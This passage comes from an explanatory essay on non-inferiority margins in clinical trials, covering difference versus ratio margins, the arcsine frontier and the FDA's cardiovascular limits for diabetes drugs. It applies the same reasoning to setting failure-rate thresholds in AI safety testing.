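Investigators choose a difference margin, in percentage points, that seems reasonable at the baseline they expect. If the true baseline is much lower, the same margin allows a much larger relative increase. Leening and Mahmoud (2021), in *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, found this problem in several of the 59 heart trials they reviewed. In one comparison of artificial heart valves, the investigators expected complications in 30.8% of patients and allowed an increase of 8.5 points, a ratio of 1.28. Only 9.6% of patients with the standard valve had complications, so the margin allowed a ratio of 1.89.

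Greco, Spagnolo and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials*, took 48 comparisons with difference margins and rescaled each margin to the observed baseline, which keeps the implied ratio constant. Eleven verdicts changed, ten from pass to fail and one from fail to pass. None of the ten trials that had originally declared success warned about the issue in its conclusions.

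*ISAR-SAFE* (Schulz-Schüpke, Byrne and colleagues, 2015) compared 6 months of the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel with 12 months after the insertion of a coronary stent. The researchers expected 10% of patients to die or suffer a heart attack, stroke, stent clot or major bleed. They set the margin at 2 percentage points because they considered a relative increase of more than 20% clinically important. The actual rates were far lower than expected, at 1.5% in the 6-month group and 1.6% in the 12-month group. The upper limit for the difference was 0.5 percentage points, so the shorter treatment was well within the margin.

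At a baseline of 1.6%, however, a 2-point margin would have allowed a rate of 3.6%, more than double. For the trial's main outcome, the interval for the hazard ratio, which is similar to a risk ratio but takes account of timing, ran from 0.55 to 1.50. Quartagno and colleagues say that the results were consistent with a threefold increase in risk, but that was true only of some rarer events, such as stent clots, which occurred in five patients on the shorter treatment and three on the longer one. The choice of scale still determined whether the trial passed, because an upper limit of 1.50 would have failed a ratio margin of 1.2.

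A ratio margin would have stayed strict, but it would have required a much larger trial. According to Gibson (2024), in *Reducing Inferiority in the Design, Conduct, Analysis, Reporting, and Interpretation*, ISAR-SAFE would have needed 40,000 patients, ten times as many as it enrolled, to use a margin rescaled to the observed baseline. A treatment that appears to be better can also fail a ratio margin. Greco and colleagues examined a trial that used genetic tests to choose anti-clotting drugs, in which 5.1% of the tested patients had a bad outcome, compared with 5.9% of the others. With a rescaled margin, that trial no longer passed. Gibson wants regulators and journals to require that new treatments satisfy both an absolute and a relative margin.

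Collecting more data is easier in AI testing, where a developer can often run another 100,000 prompts in a day. Collecting enough becomes very difficult when each test takes hours or needs a human expert, or when failures are so rare that even millions of prompts produce only a few.

### When failures are more common than expected

OVIVA, a British trial, compared oral with intravenous antibiotics for bone and joint infections. Intravenous treatment is inconvenient and carries risks, and its antibiotic-related costs are about ten times higher, according to the protocol, *Oral versus intravenous antibiotic treatment for bone and joint infections (OVIVA)* (2015). A pilot at one experienced hospital suggested that intravenous treatment would fail in 5% of patients. Because oral treatment had clear advantages, the investigators were willing to accept a failure rate of up to 10% for it.

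Partway through the trial, the failure rate across all centres and both groups was 12.5%. The original margin of 5 percentage points now meant that oral treatment had to fail in fewer than 17.5% of patients, which doctors might consider too strict. If the investigators had defined the margin as a ratio of 2, the limit would have been 25%, which doctors might consider too lax. White and colleagues calculate that the trial's power, meaning its chance of passing an equally good treatment, fell from 90% to less than 60% with the difference margin. In a larger trial designed around the ratio, power would have risen to almost 100%.

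The investigators raised the margin to 7.5 points, which set the limit at 20%. The trial's data monitoring, steering and ethics committees approved the change.

### The non-inferiority frontier

Quartagno and colleagues propose settling such questions before a trial begins. Investigators would replace the single margin with a *non-inferiority frontier*, a curve that gives the highest acceptable failure rate for every possible baseline. Every fixed margin implies a frontier. A fixed difference produces a line parallel to the line of equal risk, while a fixed ratio produces a steeper line through zero.

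They suggest a curve between the two, based on the arcsine function. With rates written as proportions, it keeps this quantity constant:

D = arcsin(√highest acceptable rate) − arcsin(√baseline)

For OVIVA, the investigators' original judgement that 10% was acceptable at a baseline of 5% gives D = 0.322 − 0.226 = 0.096. At a baseline of 12.5%, arcsin(√0.125) is 0.361, and adding D gives an angle whose sine is 0.442. The square of 0.442 is 0.195, so the limit is 19.5%, very close to the 20% the investigators chose on clinical grounds.

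| Frontier | Limit at a 12.5% baseline | Patients per group in the original design |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed difference of 5 points | 17.5% | 400 |
| Arcsine | 19.5% | 568 |
| Fixed ratio of 2 | 25% | 832 |

The sample sizes give each design 90% power if both treatments fail in 5% of patients. All three designs set the limit at 10% when the baseline is 5%, but the ratio design needs more than twice as many patients as the difference design.

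After the arcsine transformation, the random error in a measured rate depends almost entirely on the number of patients, not on the rate itself. A wrong forecast of the baseline therefore has little effect on the power of a trial that uses the arcsine curve.

The curve is less attractive for AI failures that are already rare. Suppose a regulator accepts a rise from 0.10% to 0.15% and applies each frontier to other baselines.

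| Reference's failure rate | Limit with a fixed difference | Limit with the arcsine curve | Limit with a fixed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.05% | 1.15% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.029% | 0.015% |

If the reference turns out to fail only 0.01% of the time, the arcsine curve allows the candidate to fail almost three times as often. At a baseline of one in a million, it allows 66 times as many failures. The curve keeps the test's power stable by allowing a larger ratio of candidate to reference failures as failures become rarer, which a safety regulator may not want.

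Investigators can instead choose a few points on the frontier by judgement and join them. *The Smooth Away From Expected (SAFE) non-inferiority frontier* (Quartagno, Chan and colleagues, 2023) does this for D3, a trial of two-drug treatment for children with HIV. The trial's designers expected the standard three-drug treatment to fail in 12% of children and set a margin of 10 percentage points. The arcsine curve would have required a sample 32% larger, which was not feasible. After talking to clinicians, the researchers kept the 10-point margin for baselines of 9% or more, reduced it to 8 points at a baseline of 5% and 5 points at 1%, and joined these points with a smooth curve.

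In one of their invented results, 2 of 185 children fail on the standard treatment and 10 of 185 on the new one, which puts the upper limit for the difference at about 7.9 points. The new treatment would pass with the original margin despite five times as many failures, but not with the reduced margin of about 5 points.

### Changing the margin after seeing the baseline

Reading the margin off a frontier after the results are in creates a new problem, because the same data are then used to set the margin and to judge whether the candidate meets it. If the reference happens to fail more often in the test than it normally would, then on the difference scale the candidate looks better by comparison and the margin widens, and both errors make a pass more likely.

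Quartagno and colleagues measured the effect by simulating 100,000 trials for each of many scenarios, using the arcsine curve as the standard for an acceptable treatment. In the main simulations, they changed the margin whenever the observed baseline was more than 1.25 points from the expected 5%. The false-pass rate, which should have been 2.5%, was just above 3.5% at baselines over 5% and reached 4% to 5% at baselines below 4%. When they used ratio margins and changed them if the observed baseline was off by a factor of more than 1.25, the false-pass rate stayed below 2.5%. The two errors have opposite effects on the ratio scale, because the arcsine curve allows a smaller ratio as the baseline rises.

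If the frontier represents what the regulator considers acceptable, leaving a difference margin unchanged is unsafe, because when the baseline is lower than expected, the old margin is too generous and false passes become more common. For difference margins, *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in noninferiority trials* recommends changing the margin but applying a stricter test. A nominal false-pass rate of 1% kept the actual rate at or near 2.5%, but reduced power by about 8 or 9 percentage points. The study's 2019 preprint estimates that a trial of 800 patients would need 990 to make up for the stricter test.

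OVIVA used no such correction. *Cost-effectiveness of oral versus intravenous antibiotics (OVIVA)* (2020) reports that the final analysis compared the new 7.5-point margin with a 90% interval. This gives a false-pass rate of about 5% before any allowance for the change in margin.

AI testers can avoid most of this difficulty because they can run the reference whenever they like. They can measure its failure rate on one set of prompts, use the frontier to set the margin, and then compare the two configurations on fresh prompts, so the results being compared don't also set the margin. A fixed ratio doesn't require the first measurement, which is a practical reason to prefer it for rare failures, perhaps with an absolute cap on the candidate's failure rate.

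## How the size of a margin is justified

A margin of 1.5 allows a chatbot to fail up to 50% more often than its predecessor. The mathematics of the test does not determine whether the margin should be 1.2, 1.5 or 3, so whoever sets it needs to justify the choice. Drug regulators recognise two kinds of justification. A *statistical justification* starts from the benefit an older drug showed in past trials and requires the new drug to keep part of it. A *clinical justification* starts from the loss of benefit or added risk that patients could reasonably accept.

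### Keeping part of a proven benefit

Researchers often test a new drug against an older one because giving patients a placebo would be unethical. If the older drug is only slightly better than placebo, a new drug that is slightly worse than the older one may have no benefit at all. To prevent this, the margin can't exceed the older drug's whole benefit over placebo. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) calls that upper limit M1 and the largest clinically acceptable loss M2, which is usually smaller.

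The most common way to calculate the margin is the *fixed-margin method*. The European Medicines Agency illustrates it with an invented example:

1. Researchers pool the past trials of the older drug against placebo. The drug's estimated benefit is 13 points on some scale, with a 95% interval from 10 to 16.
2. They take the cautious end of the interval, 10 points, as the largest possible margin.
3. They decide how much of that benefit the new drug must preserve. If the answer is 60%, the margin is (1 − 0.6) × 10 = 4 points.
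4. They run the new trial and check whether its 95% interval rules out a loss of 4 points or more.

In the example, the new drug does 5 points better than the older one, with an interval from −1 to 11. The new drug passes because the lower end of the interval, −1, is above −4. Statisticians also call this the 95%-95% method, after the two intervals.

The same reasoning can produce a ratio. When the FDA assessed tenecteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, the comparator was a similar drug called alteplase. Past trials implied that alteplase reduced the risk of death to no more than 0.78 times the risk with placebo, a cut of at least 22%. The FDA wanted tenecteplase to keep at least half of that cut, or 11%, which meant a risk of no more than 0.89 times the placebo risk. The largest acceptable ratio between the two drugs was therefore:

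0.89 ÷ 0.78 = 1.14

The trial's upper limit was 1.104, and the FDA approved the drug. For reteplase, an earlier drug of the same type, the agency had used a margin of 1.05 percentage points, half the smallest plausible benefit of the comparator. The FDA changed to ratios because heart-attack deaths were falling even among patients on placebo, which would have made an old margin in percentage points too generous.

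### Combining the old and new evidence

The *synthesis method* skips the fixed margin and estimates the new drug's benefit over placebo directly. In the European example, the new drug is 5 points better than the older one, which is 13 points better than placebo, so the indirect estimate is 18 points. The standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in each estimate, are 3.06 for the new trial and 1.53 for the old ones. The two methods combine them differently:

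- Fixed margin: 3.06 + 1.53 = 4.59, which gives an interval from 9.0 to 27.0.
- Synthesis: √(3.06² + 1.53²) = 3.42, which gives an interval from 11.3 to 24.7.

The synthesis method has a narrower interval, so a trial that uses it can reach a conclusion with fewer patients. The method can also test whether the new drug preserves a chosen share of the benefit. But it produces no margin in points or percentages before the trial, so doctors and patients can't judge in advance whether the permitted loss is tolerable. The FDA generally wants the fixed-margin method for showing that a drug works at all, and accepts the synthesis method for showing that it preserves enough of the benefit.

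### When the old evidence no longer holds

Both methods depend on the *constancy assumption*, which is that the older drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the past ones. If its true benefit over placebo has shrunk from 13 points to 3, a new drug that is 3.5 points worse than the older drug would be within the 4-point margin but half a point worse than placebo.

Such changes are plausible because other treatments improve. For instance, ACE inhibitors reduced deaths from heart failure in trials that began before beta blockers and spironolactone became standard treatment. The FDA says nobody knows whether the benefit is the same for patients who also take those drugs.

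Requiring the new drug to preserve a large share of the benefit gives some protection, as does starting from the cautious end of the historical interval. But *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025) shows that the second safeguard's allowance for a weaker effect depends on how precise the old trials were. In the European example, the allowance is 3 points out of 13, or 23%. If the old trials had been larger and their interval had run from 12 to 14, it would have been only 8%. Large trials from decades ago would therefore get a small allowance, even if medicine had changed a great deal since.

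An AI developer could justify a margin this way when replacing a safeguard. Suppose a filter reduces a chatbot's failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, and the developer wants to switch to a cheaper one. The developer can test the chatbot with the old filter, the new filter and no filter on the same prompts, and so doesn't need to assume that an old measurement still holds. Medical researchers can rarely include a placebo group, which is the equivalent of the test with no filter.

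The result may still be far too lenient. The old filter removes 0.9 percentage points of failures. A rule that preserved half of this benefit would let the failure rate rise to 0.55%, which is 5.5 times the current rate. Even preserving 90% would let it rise to 0.19%, nearly double. A fixed share allows a larger ratio when the existing safeguard is better. The European Medicines Agency likewise warns that a drug's large benefit does not make a large loss acceptable, so a preserved share needs a separate explanation of what the loss would mean for patients.

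### Why limits on harm need a different argument

Most ratio thresholds for AI limit a harm, and there is usually no proven benefit to subtract the margin from. If an approved chatbot gives dangerous answers 0.1% of the time, its past performance can't show whether 0.15% would be tolerable.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s draft guideline of November 2025 says that safety margins should have a clinical justification, such as an acceptable increase in risk. For clinical margins on effectiveness, it advises researchers to consider which differences were treated as important or unimportant in earlier trials in the same field, and to consult experts or patients. The consultation ended in May 2026, and the EMA still lists the guideline as a draft. The FDA's 2016 guidance explicitly excludes safety, although the agency had already set ratio limits of 1.8 and 1.3 for the heart risks of diabetes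 drugs.

The two agencies also differ on how far practicality can justify a margin. The European draft rejects the use of an "arbitrary achievable margin" when a trial of feasible size can't rule out an important loss. Under the draft, researchers should instead admit that they can't demonstrate what they set out to show. The FDA is more accommodating. It says that new drugs are commonly required to preserve half of an existing drug's benefit, partly because requiring 60% or more would make trials impractically large. It might even accept a trial showing that the new drug preserved only 48%.

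The European position is safer for a limit on harm. Otherwise, a developer with a small test could argue for a wide margin, and the public would bear more risk because the developer had collected less evidence. The FDA's flexibility makes more sense for a drug already shown to work, because the remaining dispute is how much of the benefit it preserves.

The FDA and the European draft also disagree about compensating advantages. The FDA allows a wider margin for a drug that is better tolerated or has another advantage over existing treatments. Under the European draft, researchers cannot widen the margin for an expected advantage. Instead, they must demonstrate the advantage, and the regulator then weighs it against the loss. A developer who wants a wider margin for a compressed model because it will be cheaper faces the same objection. The savings may justify approval, but counting them in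 both the margin and the final decision would give them too much weight.

Drug companies have objected that this kind of judgement is unpredictable. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, one of industry's main concerns about the FDA's 2010 draft was that it defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively". The final version did not redefine it. The FDA also responds to the legal concern that M2 in effect requires a new drug to compete with existing ones, although US drug law contains no such standard. It cites a 1995 government statement that new treatments must be as effective as approved alternatives when a disease is life-threatening, can cause irreversible harm or is dangerously contagious.

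Critics are right that the choice of margin is subjective, but a formula would not remove the problem. A rule such as "preserve half" is precise, but someone still has to decide that half is enough. A regulator can make the judgement more predictable by publishing its reasons and applying the same margin to similar products.

### How researchers choose margins in practice

Many researchers give no reasons for the margin they choose. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* (Totton, Julious and colleagues, 2024) covers 114 trials. Among the 58 that set the margin as a difference in proportions, the median margin was 8 percentage points. As a share of the expected rate in the comparison group, the median margin was 20%.

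Only 62 of the 114 trials included a justification for the margin. Another 24 had none, although their documents were detailed enough to include one, and the remaining 28 had too little documentation to tell. Of the 62 justifications, 49 were based on clinical importance and 13 on statistical considerations. Only 6 used both, which guidelines recommend. Thirteen cited the margins of earlier non-inferiority trials, and 20 used patients' views.

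In cancer research, margins are often hazard ratios. *A systematic review of noninferiority margins in oncology clinical trials* found that margins in 192 trials using hazard ratios ranged from 1.05 to 2.05, with a median of 1.29. Under a margin of 1.29, a new treatment could pass with a rate of death or relapse up to 29% higher than the standard treatment's. The median was 1.25 in trials with more than 1,000 patients and 1.30 in smaller ones. Researchers may have widened margins to make small trials feasible, but they may also have enrolled more patients because a strict margin required it.

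These figures are a poor guide to safety margins. The review excluded trials that reported only adverse events, so 1.29 mostly reflects how much effectiveness cancer researchers will give up for a treatment that is easier to tolerate, more convenient or cheaper.

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a reason. The oncology review found a stated rationale in 88% of its 285 trials, but it counted weak explanations, such as statistical appropriateness or feasibility, in 25 trials. *Justification, Margin Values, and Analysis Populations for Oncologic Noninferiority and Equivalence Trials* (Kleber, Sherry and Arifin, 2025) concluded that few published cancer trials explain their margins. *Non-Inferiority Trials*, a review of methods and reporting across medicine, found that the share of trials giving a rationale rose from 36.7% in 2014 to 56.8% in 2019, and the share that took account of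 patients' values rose from 0.3% to 20.7%.

Totton and colleagues cite a review that found a more troubling pattern in heart trials that measured deaths. The median increase in deaths that researchers tolerated in non-inferiority trials was larger than the median difference that researchers treated as important in other trials. They apparently accepted an increase in deaths that they would have considered important if it had been a reduction.

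A margin also offers little protection if researchers can change it after seeing the data. Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined how trials in the main US registry recorded their margins. Of 266 trials completed between 2010 and 2015, only 8 recorded the margin at registration, and 20 first recorded it after collecting the main data. Of 327 trials registered in 2022 and 2023, 30 recorded the margin at registration, and 6 of those justified it. Of the published articles, 94.2% stated the margin, but only 41.3% justified it.

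Reinaud and colleagues could compare the registered margin with the published one in five cases, and the two were identical in each. This gives no evidence that researchers move their margins, but five cases are far too few to rule out the practice, and most of the other trials had no public record to check. Reinaud and colleagues want registries to make the margin a compulsory field. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to register their margin before running the first prompt.

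### Deriving a margin from expected harm

Calculating the point at which a change's harms outweigh its advantages can give a margin a firmer basis. *Evidence-based sizing of non-inferiority trials using decision models* (Lansdorp-Vogelaar, Jagsi and colleagues, 2019) does this for a European trial of people who had small, low-risk growths removed from the bowel. One group would have colonoscopies after 5 and 10 years, and the other only after 10. Fewer examinations mean less anxiety and discomfort but possibly more cancer. The trial's designers expected 1% of patients to develop bowel cancer within 10 years under the standard two-colonoscopy schedule and were willing to accept up to 1.5%, a ratio of 1.5.

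Lansdorp-Vogelaar and colleagues simulated both schedules and measured the results in *quality-adjusted life years*, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. They assumed that each colonoscopy reduced a patient's healthy life by the equivalent of 3.1 days. The lighter schedule gained 8.3 quality-adjusted years per 1,000 patients if the cancer risk stayed at 1%, but lost 5.1 if the risk was 1.5%. The gains and losses balanced at 1.42%, so the original margin was slightly too wide.

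| Basis for the margin | Highest acceptable cancer risk | Ratio to the 1% baseline | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judgement | 1.50% | 1.50 | 13,766 |
| Health effects only | 1.42% | 1.42 | 19,234 |
| Colonoscopy 20% less burdensome | 1.40% | 1.40 | 21,206 |
| Colonoscopy 20% more burdensome | 1.45% | 1.45 | 16,754 |
| Health effects and costs | 1.62% | 1.62 | 8,826 |

The calculation still relied on judgement, because the researchers had to assume how unpleasant a colonoscopy is, but it made that judgement visible. Anyone who disagrees with the 3.1 days can change the figure and see that the margin barely moves. The decision to count money affects the margin much more.

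A regulator could build a simple version for a chatbot. Let N be the number of conversations a year, p the approved version's failure rate in real use, h the share of failures that cause a serious injury, and H the number of additional injuries that the regulator would tolerate. The margin is then:

M = 1 + H ÷ (N × p × h)

With ten million conversations a year, a failure rate of 0.1% and one injury per 1,000 failures, the approved version causes 10 injuries a year. If the regulator would tolerate two more, the margin is 1.2. If the number of conversations doubles, the margin falls to 1.1.

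The least reliable input is h, because few developers know what users do after receiving a dangerous answer. The margin rises to 3 if only one failure in 10,000 causes an injury and falls to 1.02 if one in 100 does. Researchers in the colonoscopy study had decades of data on cancer and its treatment, but for a new AI system, the plausible values of h alone could produce almost any margin that anyone might propose. The calculation is still useful because it shows which assumptions a margin of 3 requires.

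### Anthropic's limits for biological risk

In 2025, Anthropic used a harm model to set ratio limits. The system card, or safety report, released with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, and the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed, with 8 to 10 people in each group. Anthropic divided each assisted group's average score by the internet-only group's average and called the result *uplift*.

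Anthropic judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of 5 or more, or an average score of at least 80%, would indicate significant additional risk. It derived these figures from what it called a simplified internal threat model, which it used to estimate the increase in expected harm since 2023. Without the model's inputs, outsiders can't tell why the lower limit is 2.8 rather than 2 or 4.

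The internet-only group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. The uplift was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The Opus 4 figure is below the limit of 2.8, but with so few participants its 95% interval would extend well above 2.8, so Opus 4 would not have passed a non-inferiority test. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

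The upper limit of 5 was also impossible to reach, because the internet-only group scored 25% and even a perfect score would have given an uplift of only 4. Of the two limits, only the absolute one of 80%, equivalent to an uplift of 3.2 in this trial, could have been reached. A ratio derived from a harm model can therefore fail in practice if nobody checks it against the scores that the comparison group is likely to get.

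### Weighing a wrong approval against a wrong delay

A regulator could instead express both savings and harm in money. Suppose a compressed chatbot would save $4 million a year, and the current version's failures cause $10 million of harm a year. If the compressed version fails r times as often, the additional harm is $10 million × (r − 1). The savings cover this harm up to a ratio of 1.4, so the margin is set at 1.4.

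The arithmetic treats all gains and losses as interchangeable, which is easier to defend for the colonoscopy study than for a chatbot. In the study, the patients who risk a delayed cancer diagnosis are the same people who avoid an unpleasant examination. With a compressed model, the developer may keep the savings while users or strangers suffer the harm. A regulator could count only savings that reach the people at risk, or require the developer to compensate them, but either choice would change the margin.

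Costs are more useful for deciding how strong the evidence must be. Let P be the probability that a candidate is unacceptably unsafe, A the cost of wrongly approving it and D the cost of wrongly delaying an acceptable one. Approval has the lower expected cost when:

P × A < (1 − P) × D

If a wrong approval does 39 times as much harm as a wrong delay, the regulator should approve a candidate only when P, the probability that it is bad, is below 1 in 40, or 2.5%. This threshold happens to match the usual false-pass rate, but P is a different quantity because it also depends on how often developers submit bad candidates.

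The relative harm of a wrong approval and a delay varies from one release to another. If an update fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, a delay leaves users with a dangerous system, so weaker evidence may be enough to approve it. If the update only makes the chatbot cheaper to run, a month's delay does little harm. When a failure could cause large-scale, irreversible harm, the damage from a wrong approval may be too uncertain for the calculation to help, and a strict absolute limit is easier to defend.

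### Borrowing a number or agreeing on one

The quickest option is to copy an existing margin. Sandoval and colleagues took their ratio of 1.1 for software bugs from medical practice because their own field had no standard. The FDA accepts a margin from an earlier trial for the same use if the evidence behind that margin is relevant to the new trial. Totton and colleagues note that, according to guidelines, the margins of other trials are not a suitable justification, though about a fifth of the justifications they found cited such margins.

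Following precedent makes decisions consistent and harder for a developer to manipulate. But a copied number can stay in use after the circumstances that made it reasonable have changed. AILuminate's 1.5 is the most obvious precedent for a chatbot, but it separates two grades in a guide for buyers and was not designed as an approval rule.

When there is no suitable precedent, experts can try to agree on a margin. *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials* found that 42 of 68 margins that researchers had set by less common methods relied on expert opinion. This category included the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Lansdorp-Vogelaar and colleagues object that such judgements may not be reproducible or systematic, especially about long-term effects. AI experts may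 also work for the companies that the margin would regulate, and the panel may not include people whom the failures would harm.

Experts can judge the inputs of a harm model better than they can pick a ratio directly. A panel estimating how many dangerous answers lead to injuries can look for evidence, and outsiders can challenge its estimate. Users and other people at risk should have a say in how many additional injuries are tolerable, since that is not a technical matter. The regulator can then calculate the margin, compare it with any precedent and explain a large difference. If the inputs are so uncertain that they support margins of both 1.02 and 3, the regulator should choose one near the strict end until better data arrive.

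## The FDA's ratio limits for diabetes drugs

From December 2008 to March 2020, the FDA asked companies to show that each new drug for type 2 diabetes did not raise the risk of heart attacks, strokes and related deaths beyond a fixed ratio. Companies enrolled tens of thousands of patients to meet that standard. Their trials show in detail how ratio limits on a rare harm work in practice.

### The rosiglitazone warning

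High blood sugar damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over many years. Lowering it reduces this damage, so the FDA approved diabetes drugs that lowered blood sugar more than a placebo did. People with diabetes are also two to four times as likely as others to die of cardiovascular disease, but it was much less clear whether the drugs protected the heart. A drug could lower blood sugar and still cause heart attacks.

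In May 2007, Nissen and Wolski pooled 42 trials of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug the FDA had approved in 1999. Turner (2020) recounts the episode in *FDA's New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety of New Drugs*. The odds ratio for a heart attack was 1.43, with a 95% interval from 1.03 to 1.98, so the data were compatible with anything from almost no increase in risk to a near doubling. Many researchers criticised the analysis, including Turner, who had told the FDA's advisers that it deserved no weight.

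The advisers voted 20–3 that rosiglitazone increased the risk of reduced blood flow to the heart, but 22–1 to keep it on the market, according to FDAnews' *FDA Advisory Committees Recommend Keeping Avandia on Market*. They evidently thought the evidence justified concern but not a ban.

In earlier trials of another diabetes drug, muraglitazar, 35 of 2,374 patients died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 in the comparison groups, a ratio of 2.2. The drug never reached the market. In July 2008, another advisory committee voted 14–2 to require long-term evidence about heart risks even for drugs that had shown no sign of danger. FDAnews' *Diabetes Drugs Must Undergo Cardiac Safety Studies, Advisory Committee Says* reports that members expected such a study to last five years and would let the study continue after approval. The FDA published its guidance that December.

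### The two limits

The FDA (2018) reprinted the guidance in a background document for its advisers. It required companies to compare patients taking the new drug with a control group and calculate a risk ratio for major heart events, which had to include cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes. The consequences depended on the upper end of the ratio's 95% interval.

| Upper end of the interval before approval | Consequence |
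|---|---|
| 1.8 or more | The company needs another large safety trial before it can apply |
| From 1.3 up to 1.8 | The FDA may approve the drug, but the company must generally run a trial after approval to bring the upper end below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | The FDA may approve the drug, generally without a further heart trial |

In the two lower bands, approval also required that the drug's overall benefits outweigh its risks.

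The FDA said that a measured ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if its confidence interval ended below 1.8. Such an interval would start at about 1.25 or higher, so the data would show that the drug increased the risk. A non-inferiority test alone can pass a candidate whose whole interval is above 1, as the larger of the earlier chatbot tests did.

The guidance also changed how companies collected the evidence. An independent committee had to decide which events counted, without knowing which treatment each patient had received. Companies also had to enrol older and sicker patients, who would have more heart events. They had to follow patients for longer than the usual three to six months, and the guidance suggested a minimum of two years.

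Saxagliptin, a drug already under review when the guidance appeared, shows why the judging of events mattered. Doctors in its early trials had reported heart problems in their own words, with no common procedure. When FDA reviewers searched these reports using a broad list of terms, they found 58 events among 3,356 patients on saxagliptin and 25 among 1,251 other patients, an odds ratio of 0.90. With a narrower list, they found 4 events in the saxagliptin group and 7 in the other group, an odds ratio of 0.21. The drug appeared roughly neutral or highly protective, depending on the list. A later trial with 1,222 independently judged events found a ratio of 1.00.

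### Why there were two stages

A *staged margin* allows approval on a loose limit and then requires the developer to meet a stricter one. According to the slides released with Chong's *Introductory Remarks* (2018) at an FDA meeting, the reason for the two stages is that a trial needs about 122 heart events to rule out a ratio of 1.8 but 611 to rule out 1.3.

With 122 events, a drug that doubled the risk would have less than a 1% chance of meeting the 1.8 limit. A drug that raised the risk by half would meet it about one time in six, but would have almost no chance of meeting the 1.3 limit with 611 events. The early test therefore blocked very dangerous drugs, and the later one could detect moderate harm. Patients got new drugs sooner, but took them while their moderate risks were still unknown. The average follow-up in the major trials ranged from 1.5 to 3.8 years.

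Companies could use one trial for both stages. The maker of canagliflozin combined 40 events from its early trials with 161 from a larger trial that was still running. This gave a ratio of 0.91 and an upper end of 1.22. The maker of semaglutide instead ran a separate trial before approval.

The guidance doesn't explain how the FDA chose 1.8 or 1.3. According to an FDA background document, most members of the 2008 committee considered an upper limit between 1.2 and 1.4 reasonable, which would account for 1.3. The document doesn't give a similar explanation for 1.8. Feasibility probably influenced the choice, since ruling out a ratio of 1.1 would have taken 4,627 events, but the FDA did not say so. The European Medicines Agency set similar requirements in 2012 without numerical margins, according to *Clinical Development Approaches and Statistical Methodologies to Prospectively Assess the Cardiovascular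 Risk* (2015).

If 3% of patients have a major heart event each year, a ratio of 1.3 means 9 more events per 1,000 patients each year, and a ratio of 1.8 means 24 more. The FDA weighed such figures against a drug's benefits separately in each approval decision.

### What the trials found

By October 2018, eight drugs had completed trials under the guidance. The FDA's slides also cover a trial of sitagliptin, a drug the agency had reviewed before the guidance existed.

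| Drug (trial) | Patients | Heart events | Hazard ratio and interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin (SAVOR) | 16,492 | 1,222 | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) |
| Alogliptin (EXAMINE) | 5,380 | 621 | 0.96 (0.80 to 1.16) |
| Sitagliptin (TECOS) | 14,671 | 1,690 | 0.98 (0.89 to 1.08) |
| Lixisenatide (ELIXA) | 6,068 | 805 | 1.02 (0.89 to 1.17) |
| Exenatide (EXSCEL) | 14,752 | 1,744 | 0.91 (0.83 to 1.00) |
| Liraglutide (LEADER) | 9,340 | 1,302 | 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97) |
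| Semaglutide (SUSTAIN-6) | 3,297 | 254 | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.95) |
| Empagliflozin (EMPA-REG OUTCOME) | 7,020 | 772 | 0.86 (0.74 to 0.99) |
| Canagliflozin (CANVAS) | 10,142 | 1,011 | 0.86 (0.75 to 0.97) |

The intervals are at or very close to 95%, except alogliptin's, which is 98%. The trials of sitagliptin and lixisenatide also counted hospital stays for unstable angina, a dangerous form of chest pain.

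No trial found an increase in major heart events. The highest upper end of any trial's confidence interval was 1.17, so every drug met the 1.3 limit. The nine trials recorded about 9,400 events in 87,000 patients. Before the guidance, the FDA had far less data. When it reviewed saxagliptin, liraglutide and alogliptin, a narrow search of their early trials found 40, 38 and 18 events, respectively.

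Four of the drugs clearly reduced major heart events. Empagliflozin had the most striking result, with 3.7% of patients dying of cardiovascular causes, compared with 5.9% on placebo. Non-fatal strokes were slightly more common with the drug, but that could easily be due to chance. In December 2016 the FDA approved empagliflozin for reducing cardiovascular deaths, which Turner describes as the first such approval for a type 2 diabetes drug. The American College of Cardiology's *2020 FDA Guidance for Diabetes Drug Development* (2021) reports consistent heart and kidney benefits across the two classes that include these four drugs.

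The FDA designed the limits to exclude harm, but the 1.3 limit also required trials large enough to detect a benefit. A measured ratio of about 0.85 is statistically significant with 611 events, but with 122 events the ratio would have to be about 0.70.

In *Cardiovascular outcome trials of diabetes drugs*, Taylor and Leslie (2018) question how much of the benefit came from the drugs' specific effects. The 2008 committee had wanted both groups in each trial to have similar blood sugar and blood pressure. In most trials, however, patients on placebo had higher blood sugar throughout, and several of the drugs also lowered blood pressure. Doctors might have achieved part of the benefit with cheaper medicines. The imbalance also makes the safety results harder to interpret, because better control of other risks could offset a small direct harm to the heart.

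The trials also revealed harms that the limits did not cover. In the saxagliptin trial, 289 patients on the drug were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 228 on placebo, an increase of 27%. Saxagliptin's ratio for major heart events was 1.00, so a regulator who looked only at the limit would have missed this increase. Eye complications affected 50 patients on semaglutide and 29 on placebo, and canagliflozin increased the risk of amputation. The drugs' earlier trials had not revealed these problems.

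### The debate in 2018

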